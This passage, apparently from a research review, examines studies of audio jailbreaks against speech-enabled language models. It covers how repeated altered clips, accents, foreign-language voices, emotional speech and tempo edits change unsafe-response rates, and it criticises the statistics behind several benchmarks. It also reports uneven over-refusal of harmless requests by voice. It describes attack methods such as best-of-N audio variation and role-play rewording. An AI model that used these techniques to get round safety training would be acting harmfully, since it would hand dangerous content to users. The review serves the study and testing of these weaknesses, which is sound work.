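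If all the edits worked through a single weakness in the frontend, we would expect a model's rate to move in the same direction under most of them. SALMONN-13B fits this pattern, but SALMONN-7B fits it less well, because its rate rises by more than 20 points under some edits and falls by more than 25 under others. The falls do not rule out a single weakness, since some edits may have damaged the speech so badly that the model could not answer the question. The emotional and celebrity clips were also made with different synthesisers, which adds differences unrelated to the named factor. Testing the idea properly would require matching the edits for how much they damage the words, for example by setting each to the same word error rate, and then checking whether the differences between edits shrink.

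### What an any-of-N rate measures

Many studies of altered speech instead make N versions of each request and count the request as a failure if at least one version gets an unsafe answer. This any-of-N rate suits a security team that expects an attacker to keep trying. It is a poor measure of a factor's effect in ordinary speech, because it rises with the number of attempts even when the changes to the sound have no effect.

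Suppose that request i has a probability pᵢ of getting an unsafe answer each time someone asks it, and that the attempts are otherwise independent. Then

any-of-N rate = 1 − average over requests of (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

If 100 requests are tried 20 times each and the average failure rate is 7%, the any-of-20 rate (the share of requests that fail at least once) depends on how the failures are spread. If seven requests always fail and the other 93 never do, the rate is still 7%. If every request has the same 7% chance of failing on each attempt, the rate is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Equal chances give the highest rate that repetition alone can produce from a given average, because any variation between requests lowers it. Real models fall somewhere between the two cases, since they answer some harmful requests readily and refuse others almost regardless of how they sound.

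An any-of-N rate can rise even when the changes make a model less likely to give unsafe answers on average. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues combined several edits at once to make 32 versions of each of 262 explicit questions. For both Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, 19 of the 20 single edits had lowered the unsafe-response rate. Yet Qwen2-Audio went from 13.3% on the unedited clips to an any-of-32 rate of 48.8%, and SpeechGPT went from 12.2% to 42.4%. GPT-4o-Audio went from 0.7% to 8.4%, but 32 independent attempts at its unedited rate would give up to about 22%, so its result does not show that the edits weakened it. The same is true of all seven models for which the study gives an any-of-32 rate.

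A tester can check whether altered audio succeeds only through repeated attempts by also asking the unaltered request N times. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this with 159 requests read by human voices in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the paper that introduced this kind of search. With 500 attempts per request, altered audio succeeded about three times as often as the repeated unaltered clip for GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as often for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But when they replayed successful versions of requests, across text, images and audio, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. They conclude that the method works by adding variety to the input rather than through any particular alteration.

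### Speaker and signal variants on ten open models

Feng and colleagues published the most recent comparison of this kind in May 2026. They made two sets of 20 versions of each harmful request in their plain-speech baseline and played them to the same ten open models. In the speaker set, a synthesiser varied the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. In the signal set, software altered features of a finished English clip, such as its tempo, pitch, volume, frequency balance, noise, echo, compression and silent padding. The first version in each set was plain, and the other 19 used random combinations of settings.

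Averaged over the ten models, the unsafe-response rate was 0.071 at baseline. It rose to 0.458 when a request was counted if any of its 20 speaker variants drew an unsafe response, and to 0.223 when the same rule was applied to its 20 signal variants. The study presents this as evidence of a weakness specific to audio, since a model may refuse one spoken version of a request but not another.

However, the 0.458 is not a measure of accent or emotion, because 1,717 of the 2,000 speaker variants were not in English. A program translated the requests into nine other languages before the synthesiser read them, so the words changed along with the voice. Another 100 variants were the plain English versions, which left only 183 English clips with an altered voice, fewer than two per request. A model that refuses less reliably in Korean or Russian would fail this test even if accent and emotion had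 no effect on it. Giving the models the translations as text would show how much of the result comes from language alone, but the comparison gives no such figures.

The number of attempts also has to be taken into account. Twenty independent attempts at a rate of 0.071 would give 1 − 0.929²⁰, or about 0.77. The measured 0.458 is well below that, so the outcomes for different versions of a request must be correlated. But 0.77 treats the ten models as one, and they differ a great deal. Working out the limit for each model separately and then averaging gives 0.51, much closer to the measured rate:

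| Model | Plain speech | Limit for 20 independent attempts | Any of 20 speaker variants | Any of 20 signal variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
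| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.071** | **0.51** | **0.458** | **0.223** |

Repetition could in principle explain the entire speaker result for the six models where that result is below the limit. The other four are DeSTA2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen3-Omni. Their limits are uncertain, because a model with no unsafe answers in 100 may still have a true unsafe rate of 2% or 3%. But the same models had just as many attempts with the signal variants, and Fun-Audio-Chat failed on only three requests and Qwen3-Omni on one. The speaker variants therefore probably had a real effect on these four models, and the change of language is the obvious candidate for the cause.

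There is almost no evidence that the signal variants have an effect beyond that of repetition. The result exceeds the limit only for Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, by three requests and one request respectively. The changes were also mild, with an average word error rate of 1.9% in a trial of 160 signal variants. Stronger noise or echo might have a larger effect.

The comparison lacks a third set of 20 versions with nothing deliberately changed. For the speaker variants, the synthesiser would produce 20 readings in the same neutral English voice, which would differ slightly in timing and melody. Replaying one recording would not work, because Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding, so an identical clip should get an identical answer. If the 20 readings gave a rate of 0.15, most of the 0.458 would come from the changes of language and voice, whereas a rate of 0.40 would mean that most of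 it came from having 20 chances. For the signal variants, a similar control would be 20 trivial edits, such as adding a few milliseconds of silence.

The appendix does not give unsafe-response rates for single factors either. It shows how often each accent, emotion, noise type and so on appears among the successful versions, and Feng and colleagues warn against reading these shares as effects. A setting can appear often because it was sampled often, and the plain version is in every set by design. Single-factor rates could still be estimated because the settings were combined at random. If the models' answers to all 20 versions are on record, someone could divide the number of unsafe answers for each setting by the number of clips that used it, and do this for the English clips alone.

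Feng and colleagues also rewrote each request once as a role-play, spoken in the plain voice, and this had a success rate of 0.376. Changing the words once was nearly as effective as changing the speaker 20 times, and far more effective than changing the signal 20 times.

### Voices, languages and edits on twelve models

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing single-factor results in *JALMBench*. They changed one property at a time in audio clips of 246 harmful requests and played the clips to 12 models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 180 answers (kappa = 0.97).

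Most changes of voice made little difference on average. The unsafe-response rate was 22.1% for the standard American voice and stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% for male and female voices, three other English accents, three other synthesisers and six human speakers. As with the 20 edits, the effect of a voice depended heavily on the model. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% in all three accents, while SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% in one of them. GPT-4o-Audio's rate stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% throughout.

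Language had a larger effect and mostly reduced unsafe answers. The average rate in each of nine other languages was lower than in English, between 6.5% and 18.9%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training data in those languages, and a model that understands a request poorly is less able to give a harmful answer. But Qwen2-Audio's rate rose in eight of the nine. These results are compatible with the high speaker result in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, because switching language can make most answers safer while still giving someone who tries several languages more chances to get an answer to a particular request from a particular model.

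Peng and colleagues also applied 18 edits modelled on those in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* and report one pooled rate per model. They do not state how they combined the 18 results, but they probably counted a request as a failure if any edit succeeded. SALMONN's pooled rate was 92.3%, whereas no single edit raised SALMONN-13B's rate above about 60% in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The average over the 12 models rose from about 22% to 54.2%. Every model's pooled rate is below what 18 independent attempts could reach without the edits, so the pooled rates do not prove that the edits weakened refusal. The commercial models' rates rose only slightly, from 3.3% to 5.7% for GPT-4o-Audio, or about six more requests, and from 5.7% to 9.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

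These rates are more useful for comparing models that share parts. Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and DiVA all use the audio encoder of Whisper-large-v3:

| Model | Standard voice | 18 edits, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 34.1% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 97.6% |

DiVA and Qwen2-Audio start from almost the same rate and then diverge. If the encoder's handling of distorted sound determined the outcome, their results should be more alike. The difference must come largely from what comes after the encoder, such as the projector, the language model and its safety training, or from further training that changed the encoder.

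Peng and colleagues argue that models which take discrete audio tokens keep more of the safety training they received in text. Their main evidence comes from plain speech. GLM-4-Voice, which uses tokens, had nearly equal unsafe-response rates for text and audio, while LLaMA-Omni, which uses continuous vectors, went from 9.6% on text to 58.9% on audio. The results on edited clips do not support a general advantage for tokens. The three token-based models had pooled rates of 61%, 70% and 91%, an average of 74%, compared with 59% for the seven open models that use continuous vectors. These averages are weak evidence about the effect of tokens themselves, because there are few models and they differ in many other ways.

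With 600 altered versions of each request, the average rate reached 88.9%; the rate was 65.4% for GPT-4o-Audio and 97.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would, over 600 independent answers, falsely mark 45% of requests as failures. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged answer, and still found a rate of 71% for GPT-4o's voice interface after up to 7,200 attempts. High rates after very long searches are therefore probably real, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user with a noisy line would get an unsafe answer.

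The four comparisons also include no commercial voice model released in 2026. Peng and colleagues tested a December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio, and the May 2026 comparison covers only open models.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

The search in *Audio Jailbreak* aimed directly at refusal. Its benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 spoken prompts that already use wording designed to get past safeguards, so its starting rates are much higher than those for plain requests. Software searched over seven kinds of edit, alone and in combination, for versions whose answers looked least like a standard refusal. The limits on each edit came from the listening tests of meaning described earlier. The May 2025 version of the paper reports these results for five models:

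| Model | Non-refusal rate, original | Non-refusal rate, after search | Policy violations, original | Policy violations, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 0.356 | 0.433 | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.491 | 0.526 | 0.664 | 0.537 |
| DiVA | 0.580 | 0.674 | 0.580 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.611 | 0.737 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.249 |

All five models refused less often and gave fewer answers that broke the usage policy. This matches the invented fan example, in which garbled answers replace refusals. Relevance scores support that reading, since every model's answers became less relevant to the prompt. However, a separate harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, rose in four of the five models. Three of those increases were below 0.15, but Gemini's score rose from 3.08 to 3.43, so the edits may have made some of its answers more harmful.

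Even the rise in non-refusals is uncertain. Another table in the same version gives different starting rates for the same models on the original prompts. Measured from those rates, non-refusals rise in three models and fall in Qwen2-Audio and DiVA. The starting figures for policy violations are the same in both tables. *Audio Jailbreak* still concludes, in the abstract of its July 2026 conference version, that small changes in sound can significantly reduce safety. The May 2025 figures support that conclusion only if every answer without a refusal counts as a failure, whatever it contains.

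## Accent

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation shared by people from the same region or community, or with the same first language. It can change nearly every sound in a request without changing the words. Unlike anger or a noisy room, an accent stays with the speaker, so if it made refusal less reliable, the same people would be affected in every conversation.

### How an accent changes the sound

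Vowels differ mainly in where their energy peaks fall in the spectrogram, and those positions vary by accent. In much of the southern United States, "pen" and "pin" sound alike. Consonants vary too, and many Indian speakers make little or no distinction between "vest" and "west". Stress can fall on different syllables, as in British "GARage" and American "gaRAGE". Rhythm also varies, with American speakers shortening unstressed syllables a good deal and Singaporean speakers giving syllables more even lengths.

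A speech recogniser picks the words that best fit both the sound and the surrounding words. This context helps it recognise many words despite an unfamiliar pronunciation, but "I need a pen" provides little context. If the recogniser returns "pin", one of the four words is wrong, which is a word error rate of 25%. Context helps least with rare words, such as drug names, and these may be what makes a request harmful.

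Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, give error rates for several accents, measured with the recogniser Whisper-large-v3. They published these only for altered clips. The two mildest alterations were a single faint echo and a whisper effect, which muffles the voice and adds slight hiss. The last column below gives the unsafe-response rate for unaltered clips, averaged over five models:

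| English voice | Word error rate, faint echo | Word error rate, whisper effect | Unsafe responses, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 9.3% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Philippine | 9.5% | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Australian | 10.2% | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Singaporean | 10.2% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Nigerian | 10.8% | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| South African | 11.8% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Kenyan | 25.9% | 346% | 2.4% |

Three of the accents have error rates within about one percentage point of the American voice's, and the Nigerian and South African voices' rates are up to five points higher. When echo is added, the Kenyan voice's error rate is nearly three times the American voice's. An error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, and the 346% rate probably comes from transcripts in which Whisper kept repeating a phrase. Each of the six non-American accents is represented by a single synthetic speaker,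 so the Kenyan result may be due to that particular voice rather than to Kenyan English.

The voice that Whisper transcribed worst did not get noticeably more unsafe answers than the others. Even with the whisper effect added, its unsafe-response rate rose by only about one point. A large recognition gap between accents therefore does not necessarily produce a safety gap.

### Two ways of making an accent

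The six accents in the table were one half of the experiment by Roh and colleagues. For the accent tests, they used 400 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful instructions. A commercial synthesiser read the requests in two kinds of voice. Some voices had been trained on accented English, such as Nigerian or Singaporean, and others had been trained on a different language, such as Korean or Spanish, and were given English text to read.

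The test used five open models with low unsafe-response rates on an existing leaderboard: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MiniCPM-o-2.6, MERaLiON and Ultravox. All five use parts of Whisper, so a sound Whisper handles badly could affect all of them. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

Models gave unsafe responses to an average of about 2.5% of requests spoken by voices trained on accented English, compared with 2.0% for American speech and 2.4% for the same kind of requests as text. Compared with American speech, the rate rose by a percentage point or less in four models and fell from 4.9% to 4.0% in MERaLiON. These differences are too small for the judge, Llama Guard 3, to measure reliably. When people checked 250 of its labels on other clips from the study, 1.6% were false alarms, so a rate of 2% or 2.5% could consist largely of the judge's mistakes.

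The paper reports an average of 11.4% for the foreign-language voices, but the seven sets of voices in its results average 12.8%. The lower figure would fit if the calculation included an eighth set with a rate of about 1.7%, close to that of American speech, and the dataset description does list eight sets. The increase is large with either average, and it appears in all five models, whose reported averages range from 8.9% to 14.0%.

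The paper's much larger headline increases, of up to 57 points, come from clips that combine an accent with heavy reverberation.

### What the foreign-language voices changed

The increase could come from a strong foreign accent, mispronounced words or synthesis artefacts, so 11.4% may not measure the effect of accent alone. A synthesiser trained only on Spanish has learned which sounds Spanish letters stand for, and English spelling follows other rules. Given English text, it may produce something like a Spanish accent, or it may say a different word or no word at all. It may also produce glitches and unnatural joins when it has to combine sounds in ways that were rare in its training data.

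The results vary greatly by language. Chinese voices reading English had an average unsafe-response rate of 2.8%, barely above the American voices, while the highest average for any language was 19.3%. The low rate for Chinese voices would be surprising if a foreign accent were enough to weaken refusal, because Chinese and English have very different sound systems. The rate may be low because the Chinese voices were trained on some English, as many commercial voices are, and so pronounced the words correctly. Roh and colleagues do not report whether the voices had this training.

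A more useful comparison is available for Spanish and Portuguese, because the experiment also included translated requests, which voices trained on each language read in that language. These are the average unsafe-response rates over the five models:

| Voices trained on | Reading their own language | Reading English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Portuguese | 6.3% | 15.7% |

The rate is higher when the voices read English, in all five models and for both languages. The increase seems to come from the mismatch between voice and text, which suggests mispronunciation or artefacts that appear only when a synthesiser reads a language it was not trained on. A general fault in the voices should also have affected the models when the voices read their own language, and English itself is not the cause, since the American voices had a rate of 2.0%. The comparison is imperfect, because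 the translated set had 520 requests and the accent set 400, and the paper does not state that the same speakers read both.

Transcripts could help separate mispronunciation from artefacts. If Whisper made many more errors on the foreign-language voices, changed words would be the likely cause. But the published error rates leave out the foreign-language voices reading English, the only clips whose intelligibility is in doubt. They cover only the American voice, the six trained accents and the translated requests.

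In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Roh and colleagues answered the objection that their altered audio might be unintelligible. They argued that a model that had misunderstood a request would give an off-topic answer, which Llama Guard 3 would mark as safe. An example in their paper contradicts this. They asked Qwen2-Audio, in Italian with heavy reverberation, for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model wrote about an update to a card game, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer unsafe. One example cannot show how common such errors are, but if garbled requests produce many answers of this kind, part of the 11.4% may be false positives.

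Their second argument was that the models still answered spoken common-sense questions well, with an average accuracy of 67.4% across six languages. Accuracy was 90.4% in English and between 58% and 66% in the others. These results don't measure how well the models understand English read by a Korean or Portuguese voice.

Roh and colleagues suspect that the speech synthesis affected their results. They mention acoustic artefacts from the voice generation in their paper, and in their slides they call the method of accent generation a critical vulnerability. That explanation seems to fit the evidence better than the title's "multi-accent jailbreaking". A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of the question. A tester would transcribe the foreign-language clips and have an ordinary American voice read the transcripts, errors included. If the unsafe-response rate stayed near 11%, the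 changed words would explain it. If it fell back to about 2%, the cause would be either the accent or the artefacts.

### Human speakers with and without a foreign accent

Recordings of people avoid the problem because a proficient speaker with a foreign accent still says the right words. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked 52 researchers from seven European institutions to record harmful or stereotyping statements in five languages. A short typed question followed each recording. The English group had 18 people, some native speakers and the rest proficient non-native speakers. The eight models tested included recent commercial ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-realtime-2.

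In five of the eight models, the difference between native and non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant. Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with the strong accent effects in earlier work on synthetic voices. They also warn of limited statistical power. With only 18 speakers, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. People who work in English every day may also have milder accents than many users.

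The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native speakers a harmless answer to something they had not said. This suggests that the model understood their speech less well. An unsafe-response rate would count these answers as safe, but the same misunderstanding would presumably also give non-native speakers worse service on ordinary requests.

### Gaps between pairs of accents

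Aloufi and colleagues tested directly for unequal treatment. They made 48 versions of each of 350 harmless and 350 harmful requests, for a total of 33,600 clips. The versions varied the speaker's gender, six accents (American, English, Irish, Australian, Indian and African) and four emotional states at several intensities. They played the clips to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, and a judge model gave each answer to a harmful request one of four labels, from refusal to fully harmful.

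They then compared accents two at a time using ordinal equalised odds, a measure based on the fairness criterion that two groups making the same request should get the same distribution of outcomes. A higher score means a larger gap. Phi-4 had lower scores overall than Qwen2-Audio, but its gap was larger between African accents and the English and American ones. Qwen2-Audio's largest gap was between Indian accents and the American and Australian ones. For emotion, the largest gaps were between sad voices and angry and happy ones.

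These results are weak evidence that safety training works least well for the accents that differ most from American and British English. The discussion of the results identifies the pairs of accents with the largest gaps, but not which accent in each pair got the more harmful answers. Six accents make 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps will look sizeable even if every difference is due to chance. The judge's safety labels matched a human's only 68% of the time. The accented voices were also modelled on speakers from two different collections of recordings, so some of the gap between two accents could come from differences in microphones.

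The results for gender concern the tone of the answers. Both models answered harmless requests neutrally and professionally, whatever the speaker's gender or accent. When requests were harmful, Phi-4 tended to become dismissive and Qwen2-Audio tended to moralise. The discussion reports no comparable difference between male and female voices.

### Developers' checks and accent bias

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices so that its behaviour would not depend on who was speaking, and tested it across accents before releasing it in 2024. A synthesiser produced the test speech from three of the product's own voices and from 27 English voice samples recorded by men and women from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 samples than with the product's voices. On an internal set of conversations, OpenAI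 found no variation across voices in how consistently the model followed its rules and refused requests.

The result is believable because, in the later comparison of 12 models, GPT-4o-Audio's unsafe-response rate also stayed within about one percentage point across voices and English accents. But OpenAI did not report results for individual accents, and an average over 27 voices could hide a problem with one or two of them.

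A model can refuse consistently across accents and still treat them unequally in other ways. In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) played pairs of recordings to 14 models. Both recordings in a pair had the same words, but one was in an American accent and the other in an Indian accent. The models had to choose, for example, which applicant to hire or which speaker sounded like the boss. Overall, they tended to favour the American accent. None of the tasks involved a request for harmful information, so they tested bias rather than refusal. The prompts may have produced some of this bias. In the published example for gender, the prompt tells the model to use gender as its criterion for hiring. If the accent prompts are similar, the results show which accent a model prefers after being told to discriminate.

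### Accent, speaker and language

Changing an accent usually means changing the speaker as well. The celebrity voices that Cheng and colleagues list as accents are an extreme case, since a model might even respond to who the speaker appears to be. Roh and colleagues have a milder form of this problem because they use one speaker for each trained accent, so a difference between the Singaporean and Nigerian voices could just as well be a difference between two individuals. Testers can address this by using several speakers for each accent and checking whether the accents differ by more than the speakers within each one do. Recording people who speak naturally in two accents would be better, but few such speakers are available.

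The effect of language also needs to be separated from the effect of accent. Savoldi and colleagues used native speakers for German, French, Italian and Spanish, so foreign accents did not affect those results, but the average unsafe-response rate was still 10.0%, compared with 5.1% in English. Roh and colleagues found a rate of 12.3% for German speech and 3.9% for the same requests as German text. In the 12-model comparison, however, average rates were lower in other languages than in English. The effect of language seems to depend on the models and the requests, but it is often larger than any effect that tests have shown for genuine accents in English.

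### Less protection or more refusals

A model could disadvantage speakers with a particular accent in two ways. If it refused their harmful requests less reliably, someone in a crisis who asked about self-harm would be more likely to get dangerous instructions. If it refused too readily, it would more often reject their ordinary questions, such as those about medicines or the law. An attacker can choose an accent with a synthesiser, but most users cannot change how they speak and would not know that the model was treating them differently.

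Nearly all the measurements concern responses to harmful requests. For real or properly trained accents, they show small differences or none in most models, with the gaps reported by Aloufi and colleagues as the main exception. There is much less evidence on refusals of harmless requests. Roh and colleagues, Savoldi and colleagues and the 12-model comparison did not measure them. Aloufi and colleagues included harmless requests but discuss the tone of the answers, not how often the models refused. OpenAI's check covered refusal behaviour in general, without separate figures for each accent.

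Accent may affect how often a model refuses harmless requests, because other properties of a voice can. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests harmless requests that seem harmful, changing the voice but keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, while MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. A similar gap of six to eight points between accents would mean that models wrongly refuse many more questions from some users.

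## Emotion, speaking rate, pitch and loudness

A speaker's accent stays the same, but their emotion, speaking rate, pitch and loudness vary from one request to the next. These usually vary together, so it is hard to test any of them alone. Test results so far also conflict sharply, in one case for the same model.

### How a voice carries emotion

Listeners judge emotion from a voice's pitch, energy, timing and quality together. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds open and close, often around 120 times a second for men and 200 for women. Energy is the strength of the sound, which we hear as loudness. Timing is the length of sounds and pauses, and voice quality is whether the voice sounds breathy or tense, for example. Drawing on earlier speech research, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) notes that speakers vary all four together to express emotion.

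Emotion, speaking rate, pitch and loudness are physically linked. An angry speaker pushes more air through tenser vocal folds, which makes the voice louder and higher in pitch and adds energy at high frequencies. Turning the recording down reduces the loudness but doesn't change the pitch or the relative strength of the high frequencies.

In synthetic speech, speed and pitch also change with emotion. Qian and Li had one synthetic voice read the same requests in several styles. The neutral readings averaged 150 words a minute, the angry ones 175 and the panicked ones 185. Pitch varied 1.8 times as much in the angry readings as in the neutral ones, and 2.4 times as much in the panicked ones. Qian and Li set all the clips to the same loudness, but a model that answers the angry version differently could still be reacting to speed or pitch. A tester could check for an effect of speed by speeding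 up each neutral clip to the length of the angry one and playing it to the model again.

### What speeding up speech does to the sound

There are two common ways for software to speed up a recording. Resampling plays the same sound wave faster, like a record at the wrong speed, and raises every frequency in proportion. Time-stretching cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and moves them closer together, which keeps the pitch. Here is what each does to a seven-second request at 1.5 times the original speed, using the frontend settings of Qwen3.5-Omni and a voice with a pitch of 200 hertz:

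| | Original | Time-stretched | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7.0 s | 4.7 s | 4.7 s |
| Samples | 112,000 | 74,667 | 74,667 |
| Spectrogram columns | about 700 | about 467 | about 467 |
| Encoder vectors | about 44 | about 29 | about 29 |
| Pitch of the voice | 200 Hz | 200 Hz | 300 Hz |
| Hiss of an "s" at 6,000 Hz | 6,000 Hz | 6,000 Hz | 9,000 Hz, above the 8,000 Hz limit |

With either method, each encoder vector covers 50% more speech. Resampling also raises the voice by about seven semitones and moves frequencies originally above 5,333 hertz out of the model's range.

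People who talk fast shorten pauses and vowels more than consonants, and they merge or drop sounds, so that "did you" becomes "didja". A recording sped up by time-stretching keeps every sound of the carefully spoken original, which may make it easier to recognise than real hurried speech. In their 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues accordingly list speaking rate as a property of the speaker and tempo edits as changes to the signal.

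The label "1.5 times" is also hard to interpret without the starting speed. Twelve words in seven seconds is 103 words a minute, so the faster version runs at 154, about the pace of the neutral voice in Qian and Li's tests.

Small changes in speed do little harm to understanding. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about spoken passages played at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed, with the pitch changing too. In ten major languages, no model's accuracy changed by more than 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop overall was 8.8 points, for one model on fast speech in Chinese dialects.

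Larger changes cause more problems. Speeding up recorded research discussions to 1.5 times normal speed made every speech recogniser tested in *PAREDA* (2026) much less accurate, and one recogniser's error rate on Indian speakers almost quadrupled, to 17%. Fast speech can also affect a language model even when the words can still be recognised. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) gave a model spoken examples of a task, and the model learned much less from fast examples than from normal ones, although the recogniser Whisper transcribed both equally well. Slowing the examples did not have this effect.

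Generating speech at a different pace with a synthesiser avoids the artefacts of stretching audio, but the synthesiser in *VoXtream2* (2026) produced substantially more word errors when set to a slow speaking rate.

### Six emotions on ten models

The largest controlled test of emotion is by Feng and colleagues (2025), presented at the 2026 ICASSP conference on speech and signal processing. They used the synthesiser CosyVoice 2 to read the 520 AdvBench requests in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. The synthesiser copied each emotion from a recording in CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech. Every emotion except neutral had low, medium and high intensities, which made 16 versions of each request and 8,320 clips in all. Before checking the clips, reviewers had to label a set of trial recordings with at least 95% accuracy.

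Ten models received the clips with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and gave harmful information. Each emotion's rate combines its three intensities. The last column below comes from a chi-squared test on the published rates, not from the study itself. It gives the probability that the rates for the six emotions would differ at least this much by chance if emotion had no effect.

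| Model | Unsafe, typed | Unsafe, neutral voice | Range over the other five emotions | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.2–2.8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 83% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4–1.0% | 32% |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7% | 34.2% | 21.7–32.2% | below 0.1% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | 70.8–81.0% | below 0.1% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | 67.5–71.8% | 1.5% |
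| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 17.5% | 12.8–16.4% | 5% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 3.1–8.0% | below 0.1% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.0–3.1% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2.8–4.8% | 0.7% |

With ten models, the significance threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.5%. The two SALMONN models and MiniCPM-o-2.6 are well below it, and Gemini-2.0-flash is just above it. Three models show no sign of an effect. The test is probably too strict because it treats the 16 versions of a request as unrelated, when a request that gets an unsafe answer in one voice is likely to get one in another. The models with probabilities between 0.7% and 5% may therefore include some real effects.

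Feng and colleagues conclude that each model has its own blind spot and that no emotion makes all of them less safe. The table supports the second conclusion. Of the six emotions, anger produced the highest rate of unsafe answers in two models and the lowest, or joint lowest, in six. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave more unsafe answers to the neutral voice than to any emotional one. But a highest rate among six doesn't show that a model has a blind spot, because every model would have one even if emotion had no effect. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the supposed blind spot is 6 unsafe answers to 1,560 clips.

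### Strong anger and MiniCPM-o-2.6

The clearest effect is in MiniCPM-o-2.6, whose unsafe-response rate rose from 3.3% for a neutral voice to 8.0% for an angry one. Nearly all of the rise came from high-intensity anger. Out of 520 requests in each condition, the model gave unsafe answers to 17 in a neutral voice, 18 in a mildly angry one, 19 at medium intensity and 88 (16.9%) at high intensity.

The study does not publish the paired table that McNemar's test needs, but the totals set a minimum. The statistic is smallest if no request failed in both voices, so that 88 answers became unsafe and 17 became safe:

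χ² ≥ (88 − 17)² / (88 + 17) ≈ 48

Chance cannot plausibly explain a value that far above 3.84. The same calculation is less decisive for Gemini-2.0-flash, whose unsafe rate rose from 3.1% for a neutral voice to 4.8% for a disgusted one. The largest difference is between the neutral voice, with 16 unsafe answers, and medium disgust, with 32. The statistic for that difference is between 5.3 and 16, depending on how many requests drew unsafe answers in both conditions. Since medium disgust is one of 15 emotional conditions, a careful tester would want a value above about 8.6, and the published totals do not show whether the result reaches it.

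Even for MiniCPM-o-2.6, the cause is unclear. Its non-refusal rate was 18.5 points higher for angry speech than for neutral speech, but its unsafe-response rate was only 4.7 points higher, so most of the extra answers without a refusal were harmless. This could happen if the model often failed to make out a shouted request. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues added screaming to the speech, and the same model's unsafe-response rate fell by 8.1 points. Screaming differs from acted anger, and the two studies used different synthesisers, but if agitated speech generally made the model less safe, its unsafe-response rate should have risen in both.

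Clip length also varies with emotion, which adds to the uncertainty. The study lists the same average length (7.41 seconds) and spread (1.74 seconds) for angry clips as for neutral ones. This looks like a copying error, because the overall average implies that angry clips averaged about 7.2 seconds. That is only slightly shorter than the neutral average, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the effect of strong anger, although the study does not break down clip lengths by intensity.

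### Whether medium intensity is the most dangerous

Feng and colleagues also report that most models gave unsafe answers most often at medium emotional intensity, and suggest that subtle, natural emotion may be riskier than exaggerated emotion. In their table, the rate of unsafe answers peaks at medium intensity for five of the ten models, at low intensity for two and at high intensity for two. Qwen2.5-Omni has the same rate at all three intensities.

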